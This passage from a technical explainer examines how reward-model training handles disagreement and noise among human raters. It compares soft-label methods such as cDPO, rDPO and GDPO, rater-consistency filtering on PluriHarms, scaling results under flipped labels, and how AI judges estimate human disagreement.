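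Soft labels use the same formula with a separate rate $\varepsilon_i$ for each pair, which is the share of raters who rejected the majority's choice. The best gap is then 3.5 for the two medical answers and 0.4 for the two poems, instead of 2.2 for both. Liu and colleagues do the same with graded answers. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) takes the rates from individual votes in datasets such as HelpSteer2 and MultiPref. These datasets have few votes per pair, so the rates are rough. If all four raters pick A, for example, the soft label is 100 percent, which again sets no limit on the gap.

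A third method, robust DPO or rDPO, also assumes one error rate but is meant to undo the errors. In the recipe example, when a network fits all 100 pairs with one gap, ordinary training makes that gap 1. Smoothing with $\varepsilon$ at 10 percent lowers it to 0.8, because it adds doubt to labels that already conflict. rDPO raises it to 1.3, on the assumption that errors made the raters look more divided than they were. If the 27 dissenting raters reported their real preferences, both corrections move the gap away from the right answer. Papers don't always use the names consistently, and *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) gives the smoothing formula under the name rDPO.

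*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) criticises the assumption that all pairs share one error rate. It estimates a rate for each pair from the lengths of the responses, how predictable their text is to a language model, and the current reward gap. This is more realistic, since raters probably make more mistakes with long answers. But when each pair has only one label, the method can't distinguish a surprising choice that was a mistake from one that reflects a real minority preference.

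In tests, soft labels don't always do better than labels that record only the winner. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) deliberately corrupted some of the labels in a dataset of planning tasks. It then compared ordinary DPO with two methods that use soft labels, cDPO and a new one called GDPO, which gives less weight to pairs with nearly even splits. The table shows how often each chatbot's answers beat those of Google's PaLM 2-L.

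| Labels corrupted | DPO, winners only | cDPO, soft labels | GDPO, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 83.0% | 73.4% | 84.3% |
| 20% | 81.5% | 71.7% | 82.8% |
| 30% | 79.6% | 70.6% | 81.1% |

How a method uses the soft labels evidently matters more here than whether it has them. The test also counts only wins, so a method gets no credit for learning accurate gaps. Kaufmann and colleagues' ranking method benefited from agreement among raters, but when they tried using that agreement as soft labels, they found the labels hard to use effectively.

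Mistaken labels do serious damage if left uncorrected. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reversed labels at random and compared the resulting chatbots with one trained by DPO on the original labels. Ordinary DPO won 45.9 percent of the comparisons with 10 percent of labels reversed, and 34.5 percent with 30 percent reversed. The paper's method, which gives less weight to unreliable labels, won between 53 and 55 percent at every error rate. But random reversals are easier for such methods to handle than most real ones, because they are as likely to fall on an obvious pair as on a close one.

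### Raters with no settled view

The best argument for cleaning is that some ratings don't express a preference at all, like the three conflicting scores that one rater gave the same greeting. To find raters without settled views, Ghafouri and colleagues used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated a ratio for each rater and theme:

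$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of her ratings within the theme}}{\text{average variance of random sets of her ratings}}$$

A ratio near 1 means her ratings within a theme vary as much as ratings picked at random from all her ratings. A ratio well below 1 means she treats prompts on the same theme alike. Dividing by her own usual variance avoids penalising people who use more of the scale.

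Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the most inconsistent raters changes the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters also gave harm scores 13 points higher on average. This gap suggests that inconsistency is not just random error around a shared opinion, which should have left the two halves with about the same average. A developer who keeps all the raters may therefore train a chatbot to be more permissive than the consistent raters would like.

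The evidence for filtering is weaker than it appears from these figures. In a simulation that took five raters at a time, using only the more consistent half of the raters changed the verdict on 17 prompts, but using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. Evidently, some verdicts are so close that any change of raters can reverse them.

A high ratio may also come from attention to detail rather than unstable opinions. Someone who gives 90 to every prompt about self-harm and 20 to every prompt about privacy has a ratio of zero. Someone who gives 20 to a cautious question about self-harm and 95 to a graphic one has a high ratio, even if she would give the same scores next week. Filtering by this ratio favours people who judge by topic over people who judge by detail. That could explain why the remaining raters are stricter, since a person who considers the details will find some prompts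 on a dangerous topic harmless.

Repeating the same question is a more direct test. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing each rater 5 to 8 percent of her items again, and estimate that repeating 5 percent would add 250 dollars to a 5,000-dollar project. They haven't yet tested whether filtering or weighting raters by consistency produces a better reward model. They found that inconsistency varied gradually among raters, with no separate group of bad raters to remove, and that traits such as age, education and politics barely predicted it.

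### A third of the labels reversed

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, tested how well reward models learn from highly inconsistent labels. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human raters and trained smaller models on its judgments. In one version, the large model always picked the response with the higher reward. In the other, it picked at random with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula, which changed 33.6 percent of 300,000 labels. Each pair of responses had only one label, as in most human data.

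The researchers then used the smaller models to select responses, and measured how much the best achievable reward improved with the number of comparisons $M$. The improvement grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$ for both consistent and noisy labels. For the smallest model, this formula explained 99 percent of the variation with consistent labels and 95 percent with noisy ones. Their theory predicts that noisy labels require more comparisons before the pattern appears, which they suggest is why the fit was slightly worse. They didn't measure how many extra comparisons are needed.

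The result suggests that noise may do little harm, but it doesn't show that noise helps. In the theory, consistent labels have the same upper limit on improvement as noisy ones, because finding a high-reward response depends mainly on ranking responses correctly. The simulated errors were also the least harmful kind, since the Bradley-Terry formula flips labels mostly when two responses are close in reward. Errors from careless raters or raters who share a bias would be more harmful.

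### AI judges

Companies increasingly use AI models instead of people to compare responses. The labels in the popular UltraFeedback dataset, for example, come from an AI model. An AI judge doesn't tire, and it can apply the same instructions to a million pairs. But if it gives one verdict per pair and applies the same standard every time, the labels will contain few of the conflicts that keep reward gaps finite.

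AI judges also pick winners on questions that divide people. Zhang and colleagues had one judge the MultiPref pairs, with ties allowed. It picked a winner in 73 percent of pairs where raters agreed and 74 percent where they disagreed. When raters disagreed about whether a chatbot should comply with a request, the judge preferred the compliant answer in 68 percent of cases and the refusal in 18 percent. Training on these judgments would replace a real disagreement among people with the judge's own policy on when to comply.

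A developer could instead ask the judge what share of people would prefer each answer. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, using models of 8 to 671 billion parameters on hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot answers. They compared ordinary chatbots trained with RLHF to reasoning models trained on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics.

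On items where at least a third of the raters disagreed with the majority, the reasoning models' estimates were closer to the real split than the ordinary chatbots' in only 9 of 50 comparisons. Longer reasoning rarely helped. Asking the ordinary chatbots to reason step by step did help, so reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the problem. Ni and colleagues read 40 examples in which a reasoning model and its ordinary counterpart gave different answers. In 34 of them, the reasoning model's answer assumed that everyone would apply the instructions in the same way, while the ordinary model's answer took people's different backgrounds into account. Training on problems with one right answer may encourage this assumption. The reasoning models were from the DeepSeek-R1 family, released in early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

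Even the ordinary chatbots estimated poorly. When they reasoned step by step, their estimates on the disputed chatbot answers were off by an average of 20 percentage points. Always guessing an even split would have been off by at most 17, because the researchers had chosen items on which the minority was at least a third.

Two small models trained on thousands of human labels were off by only 9 to 11 points on the same items. But on a random sample of chatbot answers, their predictions had almost no correlation with how much people disagreed, and the best large model reached a correlation of only 0.23. AI judges like these can't yet replace the individual votes that a developer didn't collect.
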